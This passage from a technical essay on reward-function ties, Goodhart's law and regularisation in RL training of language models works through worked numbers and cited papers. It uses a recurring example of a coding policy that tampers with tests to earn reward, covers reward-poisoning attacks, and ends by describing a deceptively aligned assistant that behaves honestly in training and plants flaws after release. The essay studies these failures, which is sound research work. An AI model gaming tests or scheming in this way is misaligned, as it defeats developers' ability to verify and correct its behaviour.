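| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | A and B tie |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.50 | B |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | B |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | B and C tie |
| 4 | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | C |

The optimum switches from A to B at w = 0.5 and from B to C at w = 3. A and C also tie at w = 1, but B is better than both there, so the optimum remains B.

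As w passes 0.5, the rate of unrequested changes under the optimal policy drops from 50% to 10%. But the best achievable value remains continuous because it is the maximum of three straight lines, and a tie appears only as a kink where the highest line changes. Jenkinson and colleagues prove that in their infinite-dimensional problems, too, the optimum is unique exactly where the best value is differentiable.

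Slightly different numbers would move the switches but not remove them. If A were worth 1.02 − 0.48w and B 0.79 − 0.11w, the optimum would switch at about w = 0.62 and w = 2.64. If B completed fewer than 60% of tasks, with the same rate of unrequested changes, it would never be optimal, and the optimum would switch only once, from A to C at w = 1. At least one switch is unavoidable because A is best when there is no penalty and C is best when the penalty is large.

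A tie at any particular weight is therefore knife-edge, but small changes don't prevent a tie from occurring at some weight. A tie between all three policies would still be a coincidence. If B completed exactly 60% of tasks, all three would be worth 0.5 at w = 1, but any small change to that percentage would break the three-way tie.

The measure-zero argument also assumes that nobody is aiming for the tie. Suppose the developer wants unrequested changes in about 30% of tasks, as a compromise. The optimal policy makes them in 50% of tasks at every weight below 0.5, and in 10% at weights just above 0.5. A developer who keeps raising the weight when the rate is too high and lowering it when the rate is too low will approach 0.5. A rate of 30% is optimal only at the tie, with a policy that follows A half of the time and B the other half.

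### A proxy that rotates away from the true reward

Karwowski and colleagues use the same geometry to explain Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. They treat the training reward as a proxy for the true reward. They plot each policy as a point, rather than dividing up reward space, and the point's coordinates count how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A reward is a direction in this space, and its optimal policy is the corner furthest in that direction. If the direction is perpendicular to an edge that meets this corner, the policies at both ends of the edge tie.

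The penalty example can be drawn in two dimensions, with each policy's completion rate on the horizontal axis and minus its rate of unrequested changes on the vertical axis. A is then at (1, −0.5), B at (0.8, −0.1) and C at (0.5, 0). The reward points in the direction (1, w), which rotates away from the horizontal axis as w increases. It is perpendicular to the edge from A to B when w is 0.5, about 27 degrees from the horizontal, and to the edge from B to C when w is 3, at about 72 degrees.

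Suppose the true reward has w = 1, at 45 degrees, so that B is truly best with a value of 0.7. A proxy that gives too little weight to unrequested changes does no harm until it has rotated by about 18 degrees, where A and B tie. Beyond the tie, A is the optimal policy and the true value falls to 0.5. This failure persists throughout A's cone. At w = 0.2, for example, A is the strict optimum by 0.12, with no tie nearby, and the true value is still 0.5.

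Karwowski and colleagues show a similar switch in a problem with two states and two actions. As the proxy moves further from the true reward, the policy that training leads to "snaps to a different endpoint". They also tested how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. For each environment they drew a true reward and a second random reward, blended the two to make proxies, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of cases the true reward first rose and then fell. These drops tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward.

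The drop within a single training run has a different cause from the switch between corners, because the proxy stays fixed during the run. Training starts inside the polytope and moves in the proxy's direction. If this is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the true reward rises at first. When training reaches a face of the polytope, it can't continue in the same direction, so it moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may lower the true reward. The decline can be gradual and can happen even when the proxy has a strict optimum.

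Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this. A designer who knows that the proxy is within an angle θ of the true reward should stop when the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. For an angle of 10 degrees, the threshold is about 17% of the maximum. Beyond that point, some reward within the allowed angle would get worse. The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it often stopped while the true reward was still rising, because it is designed to prevent a decline in every reward within the angle. The average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% to 44%, depending on the environment.

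## How close to a tie is close enough to matter

A reward without an exact tie still gives little protection if its best behaviour leads by less than the errors in training. The size of error it can withstand depends on both the size of that lead and the discount factor.

### The safe radius

Suppose the best action in some state beats the runner-up by a gap of d in Q. Changing every reward by at most ε moves each Q-value by at most ε/(1 − γ), so at worst the best action loses that much and the runner-up gains it. The best action therefore stays best as long as

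ε < d(1 − γ)/2.

The right-hand side is the safe radius. If d is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the radius is 0.0005, so a reward error two hundred times smaller than the gap could change the optimal action. For a whole policy, d is the smallest gap in any state.

The same threshold protects a learner against deliberate interference. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who can alter the reward at every step after inspecting the learner's current estimates. They proved that if every alteration is smaller than the safe radius, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q from experience, eventually settles on the original optimal policy with probability 1. They therefore suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. Multiplying every reward by ten widens the gaps but adds no protection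 if it also multiplies the errors by ten, as it would for the scores of a learned reward model.

Errors smaller than the safe radius cannot change the optimum, and the optimum often survives much larger ones. Suppose two policies differ in value by g. If every reward changes by at most ε, the difference can shrink by at most ε times the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the absolute differences between the policies' visit counts. Each policy's counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so that sum is at most 2/(1 − γ), which gives the safe radius again. The sum reaches this maximum only if the policies have no state-action pair in common. If they take different actions only at the first step and then pass through the same states in the same way, the sum is 2. With g at 0.1, the errors would then have to reach 0.05 to produce a tie, which is a hundred times the safe radius.

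*Smoothed analysis of stability radii for the assignment problem* (Friedlander, 2026) gives the corresponding formula for assigning n workers to n jobs at the lowest total cost. If two assignments give k workers different jobs, each total includes k costs that the other does not. At least one of these 2k costs must therefore change by at least the gap between the totals divided by 2k before the two assignments tie.

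For text with a single final reward and γ = 1, the safe radius is simply d/2, however long the responses are.

Random errors also rarely combine in the worst possible way. Suppose two scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The error in their difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the true gap is 0.01, the errors reverse the order 44% of the time. This falls to 8% for a gap of 0.1 and to 0.2% for a gap of 0.2.

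### Near-ties among many responses

The measure-zero result gives no information about how often gaps are small. Suppose N responses have independent scores, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Any of the N responses could be the winner. If its score is u, the gap exceeds e only if all the other N − 1 scores are below u − e, which has probability (u − e)^(N−1). Integrating over u from e to 1 and multiplying by N gives

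P(gap > e) = (1 − e)^N.

| Number of responses | Average gap | Probability that the gap exceeds 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.004% |

An exact tie has probability zero in every row. But with 1,000 responses, the probability of a gap above 0.01 is only about 0.00004, so if errors are around 0.01, a near-tie is almost certain.

How quickly the gap between the top two scores shrinks as responses are added depends on the shape of the distribution. Uniform scores can't exceed 1, so adding responses crowds more of them near that limit. The gap shrinks much more slowly for normally distributed scores, which have no upper limit. It averages about 0.3 standard deviations among a thousand responses and about 0.2 among a million.

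The runner-up may also be harmless. If the two best responses to the coding task are both honest fixes, it makes little difference which one scores higher. The gap between the best honest fix and the best response that tampers with the tests matters more. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 uniform scores belong to each kind of response. The chance that the best honest score and the best tampering score differ by more than 0.01 is still below 1%, and each kind is equally likely to be ahead.

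### Scores with shared parts

Independent scores are a poor model when responses have many parts in common. Suppose a response involves 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a test or explain a step, which gives about a million possible responses. Each included part adds to the score a value drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The best response includes every part with a positive value, and the runner-up differs from it only in the part whose value is closest to zero. The gap between their scores is therefore the smallest of the 20 absolute values, and it exceeds 0.001 with probability 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. If the million responses instead had independent scores drawn uniformly from −20 to 20, the probability would be about 4 in a trillion.

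A similar result holds when only some combinations of parts are allowed. Let N be the number of parts, and let φ be an upper limit on the probability density of each part's value. Beier and Vöcking proved in 2006 that

P(gap ≤ s) ≤ 2φNs.

The number of allowed combinations doesn't appear in this bound. *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) leaves the proof as an exercise. The best and second-best combinations differ in at least one part, so one of them is the best combination that includes that part and the other is the best that doesn't. For any part i, if the values of all the other parts are fixed, the best total with i minus the best total without it equals the value of i plus a constant. This difference is within s of zero only if the value of i falls in an interval of length 2s, which has probability at most 2φs. Summing this probability over the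 N parts gives the bound.

The isolating lemma is an older result of this kind for whole-number values, where exact ties have positive probability. *The singleton hypergraph is extremal for the Isolation Lemma* (Faber and Harris, 2026) proves the sharpest possible version. For a given number of independent parts, a unique winner is least likely when each option is a single part, so that no options share parts. Suppose a response must include exactly five of ten elements, each worth a random whole number of points from 1 to 100. There are 252 possible responses, and by this bound the probability of a unique winner is at least 95%. If each of the 252 had its own random score from 1 to 100, the probability would be about 22%.

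Sharing costs across assignments helps even when every assignment ties at the start. With ten workers, about 3.6 million assignments draw on only 100 costs. Friedlander takes an arbitrary table of costs for n workers and adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every entry. At any fixed level of confidence, the costs can then move by an amount of order σ/(n√log n) before the best assignment changes. This guarantee covers the worst starting table, in which every assignment costs the same.

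Neither model describes a learned reward model exactly. Responses to the same request share steps and phrases, so their scores aren't independent, but a neural network doesn't simply add up separate values for those parts. Finding out how large the gaps are in real reward models requires measuring them.

### The KL-regularised optimum

With a KL penalty, even an exact tie no longer makes the policy jump. For a single request, let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of response y, and p(y) the trained policy's. Training maximises the average under p of

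r(y) − β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)).

Define p*(y) = p₀(y)e^(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the sum of p₀(y)e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this for r(y), the p₀ terms cancel and the objective becomes

β ln Z − β · KL(p, p*),

where KL(p, p*) is the divergence of p from p*. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero if p equals p* and negative otherwise, so p* is the unique optimum.

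Tied responses make the objective flat at the top, and the penalty curves it so that it has a single peak. This curvature is called strong concavity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses it to stabilise a game in which one model writes faulty reasoning steps and another learns to detect them.

Dividing p*(A) by p*(B) removes Z and leaves a simple formula for the odds:

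p*(A)/p*(B) = (p₀(A)/p₀(B)) · e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

The formula multiplies the starting odds by e^(gap/β). If the rewards are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the odds don't change. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, checked this in a small problem with 100 actions and two separate regions of equal reward. GRPO kept both regions in use at every positive β they tried. They consider the formula a reasonable model even when developers leave out the penalty, because training starts from p₀ and usually stops well before convergence, so the policy tends to stay close to p₀.

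If behaviours A and B start with even odds, the formula gives the following probabilities for A:

| β | A scores 0.005 lower | Equal scores | A scores 0.005 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.8% | 50% | 51.2% |
| 0.01 | 37.8% | 50% | 62.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 50% | 99.3% |

With β at 0.001, the jump becomes a steep but continuous slope. A developer who changed the score difference by 0.01 in a single step would see almost the same switch as before, but finer adjustments would reveal intermediate policies. With β at 0.1, that 0.01 change would be hard to notice. Only the ratio of the score difference to β matters, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

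The starting odds also move the point at which the policy switches. If A starts out a thousand times less likely than B, the two become equally likely only when A's reward is higher by β ln 1,000, or about 6.9β. This is 0.69 when β is 0.1 and 0.0069 when β is 0.001. Under a large penalty, a behaviour that the starting model rarely shows, good or bad, can therefore earn clearly more reward than the alternative and remain rare.

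A small β makes the policy sensitive to differences in reward that the designers may not care about. GX-Chen et al. (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings, including weak regularisation and equal rewards for correct answers, define an optimum concentrated on a few kinds of answer. A better optimisation algorithm wouldn't fix this, so they rescale the rewards to make the optimum cover all the high-reward regions.

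### Xu's bound for entropy regularisation

Xu proves a continuity result for a related method, entropy regularisation. It adds α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability, to the reward at every step. In a one-step problem, this is equivalent to a KL penalty with a starting model that gives every action the same probability. Xu shows that if no reward changes by more than ε, the total variation distance between the old and new optimal policies in any state is at most

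ε/(2α(1 − γ)).

His proof has two steps. First, the regularised Q-values move by at most ε/(1 − γ), as ordinary Q-values do. Second, the optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), so when no Q-value moves by more than δ, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at most δ/(2α). For two evenly matched actions, the ratio of the distance to this bound can approach 1 as δ shrinks, so the second step can't be improved in general.

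With α at 0.001 and γ at 0.99, the constant is 50,000, so a reward change of one millionth could move the policy by up to five percentage points. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative for reward changes above 0.00002. With α at 0.1, this threshold rises to 0.002. As with the safe radius, these figures are worst cases over long chains of decisions.

### What smoothing costs

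More smoothing makes the policy less sensitive to reward errors, but also less responsive to real differences in reward. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy's expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most β ln(1/q), where q is the total starting probability of the highest-scoring responses. This is because a policy that gives only those responses, in their starting proportions, gets the maximum reward with a penalty of β ln(1/q), and the regularised optimum does at least as well on the combined objective. If q is 1%, the shortfall is at most 0.46 when β is 0.1, and at most 0.0046 when β is 0.001. Reducing β tenfold makes this limit ten times smaller and the slope at a near-tie ten times steeper.

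Entropy regularisation can do more harm with text because it treats every token as equally plausible at the start. Suppose one token out of 100,000 is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. With α at 0.1, the good token is about 22,000 times as likely as any one bad token, but there are so many bad ones that its probability is only 18%. Halving α raises this to 99.98%. A KL penalty mostly avoids this problem, since the starting model gives nonsensical tokens very low probability. Xu describes the harm as a "blurring" of the policy's output and warns that a smoothed policy may give noticeable probability to subtly flawed content whose value is close to the best.

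A KL penalty leaves some probability on every response that the starting model could give, but not every penalty does this. Friedlander considers a quadratic penalty that favours mixtures of assignments in the assignment problem. The solution remains exactly the best single assignment until the penalty's coefficient exceeds twice the largest cost change that this assignment can withstand while remaining the best.

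KL penalties have both helped and hurt in experiments with language models. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with the penalty than without it. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), which studies mathematical reasoning, raising the KL coefficient β to 0.04 in GRPO delayed the collapse of long training runs but substantially lowered accuracy, which the paper attributes to reduced exploration. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a KL penalty worked fairly well against reward hacking, but a method that penalises large gradients usually worked better. These results cover whole training runs, so they don't isolate the penalty's effect at a near-tie.

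### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Smoothing limits the effect of small reward errors, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that rare, enormous errors can make a KL penalty completely ineffective. In the paper, the training reward is the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that an output from the starting model has an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. In that case, Z in the formula for the optimum is infinite for every β, so the formula no longer defines a policy.

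This happens because KL divergence increases very little when a rare event becomes slightly less rare. Suppose a policy gives outputs with errors above t a total probability of 1/t and otherwise copies the starting model. This raises the average training reward by roughly 1 or more. The table compares a light tail, where the starting probability of such outputs is e^(−t), with a heavy tail, where it is e^(−√t). The last column uses a different penalty, the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, averaged under the new policy.

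| Error size t | New probability of such outputs | KL cost, light tail | KL cost, heavy tail | Rényi cost, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.94 | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.009 | 82 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get the same increase in training reward with ever smaller KL divergence by favouring rarer and larger errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies achieve arbitrarily high training reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. These policies behave almost exactly like the starting model, so if the true reward is light-tailed, they do almost no better on it. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of an unbounded, light-tailed true reward, the true reward of the regularised optimum grows without limit as β falls towards zero. Kwa and colleagues find a similar contrast when they drop the KL penalty and keep only the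 outputs whose training reward exceeds a high threshold.

This failure doesn't depend on a near-tie. The faulty outputs earn far more training reward than the rest, and only their low probability under the starting model keeps them rare.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open models to find out whether real reward models have heavy tails. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests a light tail. Its scores for random token strings were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best ones were so improbable that producing them 1% of the time would require about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the reward by about 0.02. They caution that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of the true reward, and that future reward models could have heavier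 tails. A bounded reward, such as a binary one, rules out this particular failure.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limiting the Rényi divergence rather than the KL divergence keeps the expected reward finite for a broad family of heavy tails, including the one in the table. Rényi divergence gives extra weight to large increases in probability, so it heavily penalizes the rare outputs that KL penalizes only lightly. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences designed to exploit the reward, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the training reward closer to a more trusted reward than KL did. One way they made the tails heavier was to apply an order-preserving power transformation to the scores. This can make a KL penalty ineffective without changing which response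 scores highest or which responses tie.

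## Rewards that produce ties by construction

The theorem that exact ties have measure zero assumes that each response's score can be set independently of the others. But designers usually choose only what to measure, such as whether a checker accepts the answer, and how many points each measurement is worth. If two responses get the same measurements, they tie no matter how the points are assigned.

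### Ties within a family of rewards

Suppose a request has a million possible responses and a checker accepts a thousand of them. A reward function assigns a number to each response, but the developer chooses only two numbers, one for acceptance and one for rejection. As long as acceptance earns more than rejection, the thousand accepted responses tie for best. The tie is therefore generic among reward functions with this two-number form, although such functions have measure zero among all reward functions.

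Many rewards with several parts have the form w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each f is a measured feature of the response and each w is a weight that the developer can tune. Two responses with the same feature values tie whatever the weights are. If their feature values differ, the weights at which they tie lie on a hyperplane, so for almost all weights the only ties are between responses that the features don't distinguish.

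Suppose the reward's features are correctness, format and length. The length term breaks the tie between a correct answer of 800 tokens and one of 900, but an honest derivation still ties with a fabricated one that has the same answer, format and length. To break that tie, the developer needs another feature, such as a grade for the individual steps, and even a small weight on it is enough.

How many responses remain tied depends on which features the reward favours. A penalty on every token may leave a single best response, the shortest correct one in the right format. If the reward favours a target length, as L1's does, a great many correct responses may tie by hitting the target exactly.

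### A precedent from game theory

Game theorists faced the same problem when they asked how many equilibria a typical game has. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Harsanyi proved in 1973 that a finite game has finitely many equilibria for almost all payoffs, provided that every combination of strategies has its own independent payoffs. *On the generic finiteness of equilibrium outcome distributions in bimatrix game forms* (Kukushkin, Litan and Marhuenda, 2008) explains that this has no immediate implications for games played in turns, because many combinations of strategies lead to the same final position and their payoffs can't vary separately.

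Kreps and Wilson (1982) therefore let the payoffs at the final positions vary, and proved that equilibria then generically produce only finitely many probability distributions over final positions. But two final positions can have the same outcome, as when different sequences of bids end with the same buyer paying the same price. Players' utilities then depend only on the outcome, and there are fewer outcomes than final positions. *On the Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Outcome Distributions in Game Forms* (Govindan and McLennan, 2001) gives a counterexample to generic finiteness for distributions over outcomes in games with three or more players.

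Kukushkin and colleagues found one with two players and four outcomes, a to d:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | c | a | b | b |
| Row 2 | d | a | a | b |
| Row 3 | c | d | b | c |

Suppose the row player values a and c at 1 and the other outcomes at 0, while the column player values a, b, c and d at 2, 1, 3 and 0. If the row player chooses the three rows with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, every column gives the column player an expected utility of 1.5. If the column player chooses columns 1 and 3 with probability 1/2 − t each and columns 2 and 4 with probability t each, every row gives the row player an expected utility of 1/2. Neither player can gain by deviating, so these strategies are an equilibrium for every t from 0 to 1/2. As t increases from 0 to 1/2, the probability of outcome a rises from 25% to 37.5%, so there are infinitely many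 equilibrium distributions over outcomes. Small changes to the eight utilities don't remove this continuum.

It exists because the table repeats outcomes. If the payoffs in all twelve cells were independent, the row player's three probabilities would have to satisfy four equations: three to make the columns equally good and one to make the probabilities add up to 1. These equations generically have no solution, but repeated outcomes make them compatible. No smaller table would work, because Litan and Marhuenda (2015) proved that outcome distributions are generically finite in two-player games if one player has at most two strategies or both have three.

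The precedent is limited because finiteness over outcomes does hold for two-player games in which the players' interests are identical or directly opposed, and a model with a single reward is closest to the case of identical interests. With one decision-maker and generic utilities over outcomes, one outcome is best. Under a pass/fail check that outcome is acceptance, but any accepted response achieves it. The precedent still shows, more generally, that a result about payoffs at one level of detail may fail at a coarser one.

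### Which distribution over rewards

Ties can be common when scores are whole numbers, even if a grader scores each response separately. Suppose the scores are independent and every score is equally likely. The table shows how often two or more responses tie for the highest score.

| Number of responses | Scores from 1 to 10 | Scores from 1 to 100 | Any real number in a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 0 |
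| 10 | 43% | 5% | 0 |
| 100 | 99.97% | 42% | 0 |

Ties are even more common with pass/fail scores. If each of ten responses has an even chance of passing, one response scores higher than all the others only about 1% of the time.

Another option is to favour simple rewards, giving each reward function a weight of 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. There are only countably many programs, so each computable reward function has positive probability, including those with ties. A program that returns 1 if the tests pass is short, and one that returns the same score for everything is shorter. But simplicity doesn't guarantee ties, because subtracting a millionth of a point per token or breaking ties alphabetically takes only a few more bits. A simplicity prior shows that ties needn't have probability zero, but the rewards developers write are better evidence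 of how common ties are.

### The flat set under a binary reward

When a binary reward accepts three responses and there is no KL penalty, the optimal policies form a triangle with one response at each corner, and all of them have an expected reward of 1. Dymetman defines the filtered model as the starting model restricted to accepted responses, and proves that it is the optimal policy closest to the starting model in KL divergence.

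The proof is one line. Let A be the starting model's acceptance rate, p₀ the starting model and p_f the filtered model, which gives each accepted response a probability of p₀/A. Any policy q that produces only accepted responses then satisfies

KL(q, p₀) = KL(q, p_f) + ln(1/A).

The last term is the same for every such q, and the other is zero only when q equals p_f.

For any β above zero, the acceptance rate of the regularised optimum is

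A·e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A·e^(1/β)).

A β of about 0.23 gives an acceptance rate of 90% if the starting model succeeds 10% of the time, and about 99% if it succeeds half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target acceptance rate and working out β from it.

He illustrates the competition between policies with five possible outputs. The starting probabilities are 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, and the checker accepts the first three, so the filtered model gives them 20%, 44% and 36%. The table compares the filtered model with three other policies. The last two columns give expected reward minus the KL penalty.

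| Policy | Acceptance rate | KL from starting model | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Filtered model 93% of the time, rejected outputs 7% | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Third output 88% of the time | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| First output every time | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

The filtered model is best in both columns. The near-copy that leaks 7% comes second when β is 0.1 but last when β is 0.01, behind a policy that always gives the same answer. A small β therefore selects the filtered model if training can reach it exactly, but otherwise it may favour a narrow policy with a slightly higher acceptance rate over a varied one.

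### When the model cannot represent the ideal

A language model may be unable to represent the filtered model. It writes one token at a time, and it can reproduce the right proportions only if its probabilities at every step reflect how likely each continuation is to end in acceptance. Repeating a single accepted answer is much easier. Dymetman argues that lowering β under these conditions pushes training towards a few accepted answers, though he presents this as a qualitative prediction without a formal guarantee.

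He tests it on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The checker accepts the 9 of 27 sequences whose first and last tokens match, and the starting model passes about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses the third token based only on the second, so it can't copy the first. With β at 0.2, gradient ascent puts 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β at 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would give about 49% to the six accepted sequences whose middle token differs from the other two, which the trained model almost never produces.

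Some of this loss is necessary for accuracy, because the restricted model that best covers the filtered model's outputs, as measured by KL(p_f, q), passes only 39% of the time. But the objective doesn't explain the last step, from three sequences to one. The restricted model can pick a first token at random and copy it twice, which always passes and yields all three sequences. In the right proportions, this mixture has a lower KL divergence than 000 alone, so it scores higher at every positive β. The final collapse must therefore come from the optimiser. Dymetman finds that gradient ascent also collapses at small β when the model can represent the filtered model exactly, and that starting from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduces the problem.

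Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show how an optimiser can narrow a policy even when rewards are exactly equal. In their simplified setting, training follows the exact gradient of expected reward, with no penalty and one adjustable number per outcome. The logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities then changes at the rate

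p₁a₁ − p₂a₂,

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. If both outcomes are accepted, a is the same for both, so the more probable one pulls ahead.

Sinha and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. For tied answers under a binary reward it is slower, because a equals the remaining failure rate, which shrinks as the model improves. Suppose two accepted answers start at 30% and 20%, a split of 60 to 40 between them, and failures make up the other half. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, Sinha and colleagues' equation gives a split of about 83 to 17, so the model's answers are markedly less varied but it still gives both.

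### Whether strategies tie when answers do

Length terms, format bonuses and unreliable checkers can give different expected rewards to answers that would otherwise tie. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, go further and argue that exact ties between strategies almost never occur. They define a strategy as a group of responses that training updates tend to strengthen or weaken together, and find that these groups roughly match recognisable solution methods. A strategy's effective reward is the average training signal over its responses. Their lemma states that two strategies have equal effective rewards with probability zero, unless all the contributions vanish or cancel, or the strategies are exactly symmetric.

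The proof resembles the hyperplane argument. If one response's contribution varies continuously while the others stay fixed, only one value makes the two averages equal. Continuous variation is a reasonable assumption for strategies that sometimes fail. If algebra solves a problem 83% of the time and geometry 81%, their expected rewards differ even though every correct solution earns 1.

The argument doesn't cover strategies that always succeed. In GRPO, as long as no update is large enough to be clipped, Huang and colleagues' formula makes a response's contribution proportional to its reward minus the average reward. Two strategies whose responses are all correct therefore have exactly the same effective reward, and nothing is left to vary continuously. A binary reward gives all accepted answers the same score, but strategies usually still differ in effective reward because their success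 rates differ. Those differences shrink as a model gets closer to perfect on a problem, so the strategies approach a tie.

Huang and colleagues use the lemma to prove that, under assumptions about learning rates and response lengths, training concentrates on one strategy with high probability. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent this if the gap between the best two effective rewards is large enough relative to β. Both results rely on a strict winner, so the loss of diversity they describe doesn't require a tie.

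### Whether the tie does harm

Losing variety among accepted answers to a question does not make the model less accurate on that question. This loss cannot by itself explain a pattern that Dymetman cites from several studies, in which training on checked answers raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose instead that a model solves each problem in a set 30% of the time, and after training it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Single-attempt accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, but pass@16 falls from 99.7% to 50%.

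Since every accepted answer counts as a success, choosing between them can cause this only if the damage spreads to problems that the model often fails. Huang and colleagues suggest that it could spread because updates from every training problem affect each strategy, so training can weaken a correct but specialised method in favour of one that works more widely.

Their experiments suggest that preserving several strategies improves accuracy. They prompted models with four solution methods per problem and penalised uneven growth between them. On AIME 2026, a competition exam, the small open model Qwen3-4B scored 56.7%, against 43.3% for the best of the standard training methods. The exam has only 30 problems, so the difference amounts to four problems, but their approach also scored higher on the other benchmarks and models they report. Supplying the four methods without the penalty improved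 scores little or not at all.

A tie does harm only if the tied responses differ in true reward. Xu shows that a policy that is optimal in training falls short under the true reward if, in some state it reaches, another action that is also optimal in training has a positive advantage under the part of the true reward that training omits. This advantage is the extra omitted reward from taking that action once and then returning to the policy. A tie between two equally good proofs offers no such advantage and leaves only the style undetermined.

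The coding task meets the condition because all mixtures of the honest fix, the badly formatted fix and tampering have a training value of 1, but their true values range from −1 to 1. With the starting probabilities used earlier, the filtered model has a true value of about 0.81, up from 0.73 before training. Collapse onto the most common accepted response would raise the true value to 1, because that response is the honest fix. On a request where the starting model tampers more often than it fixes the bug, the same collapse would favour tampering.

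Methods that restore diversity have the opposite effect. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the outcome's frequency in the sampled group. If one accepted answer appears six times in a group of eight and another twice, their rewards become 1.33 and 4. On a grid with four equally rewarded regions, ordinary GRPO settled mostly on one region, while the modified version covered all four. This is useful when the accepted outcomes are equally good, as candidate molecules in drug discovery may be. In the ideal case, the method makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. If it treated the three kinds of passing response in the coding task as separate outcomes, each would get a third of the probability. Tampering would rise from 5% to 33%, and the true value would fall to about 0.23.

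## Deceptive policies that training rewards cannot distinguish from honest ones

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training for reasons that would not hold elsewhere. A coding assistant might fix every bug honestly while it judges that it is in training, then start planting flaws once it concludes that its developers have stopped retraining it. If it always judges its situation correctly, its training record is identical to that of an assistant that is honest everywhere.

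*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) avoids the term "deceptive alignment" because people use it for several kinds of deception. It focuses instead on schemers, models that perform well in training as a way of gaining power later, for themselves or for other AI systems. A policy can tie with an honest one in training reward whenever its good behaviour depends on some condition that always holds in training, whether or not the model has a plan like this.

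### A tie that no training reward can break

The deceptive assistant and the honest one differ only in situations that training never reaches, so their visit counts in training are equal. They therefore tie under every reward, which makes the tie persistent rather than knife-edge. For example, a bonus for tidy code raises both scores by the same amount, whether the bonus is 0.001 or 1,000.

A KL penalty doesn't break the tie either. It leaves only one best way to respond to the training requests, but developers compute the penalty only on those requests, so it doesn't determine how the model behaves on others.

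Xu's discontinuity theorem doesn't cover this form of deception, because the theorem requires a nearby reward that favours one tied action over the other. A reward that penalises flaws planted after release would meet this requirement in theory, but training can't use it because training collects no rewards from situations after release.

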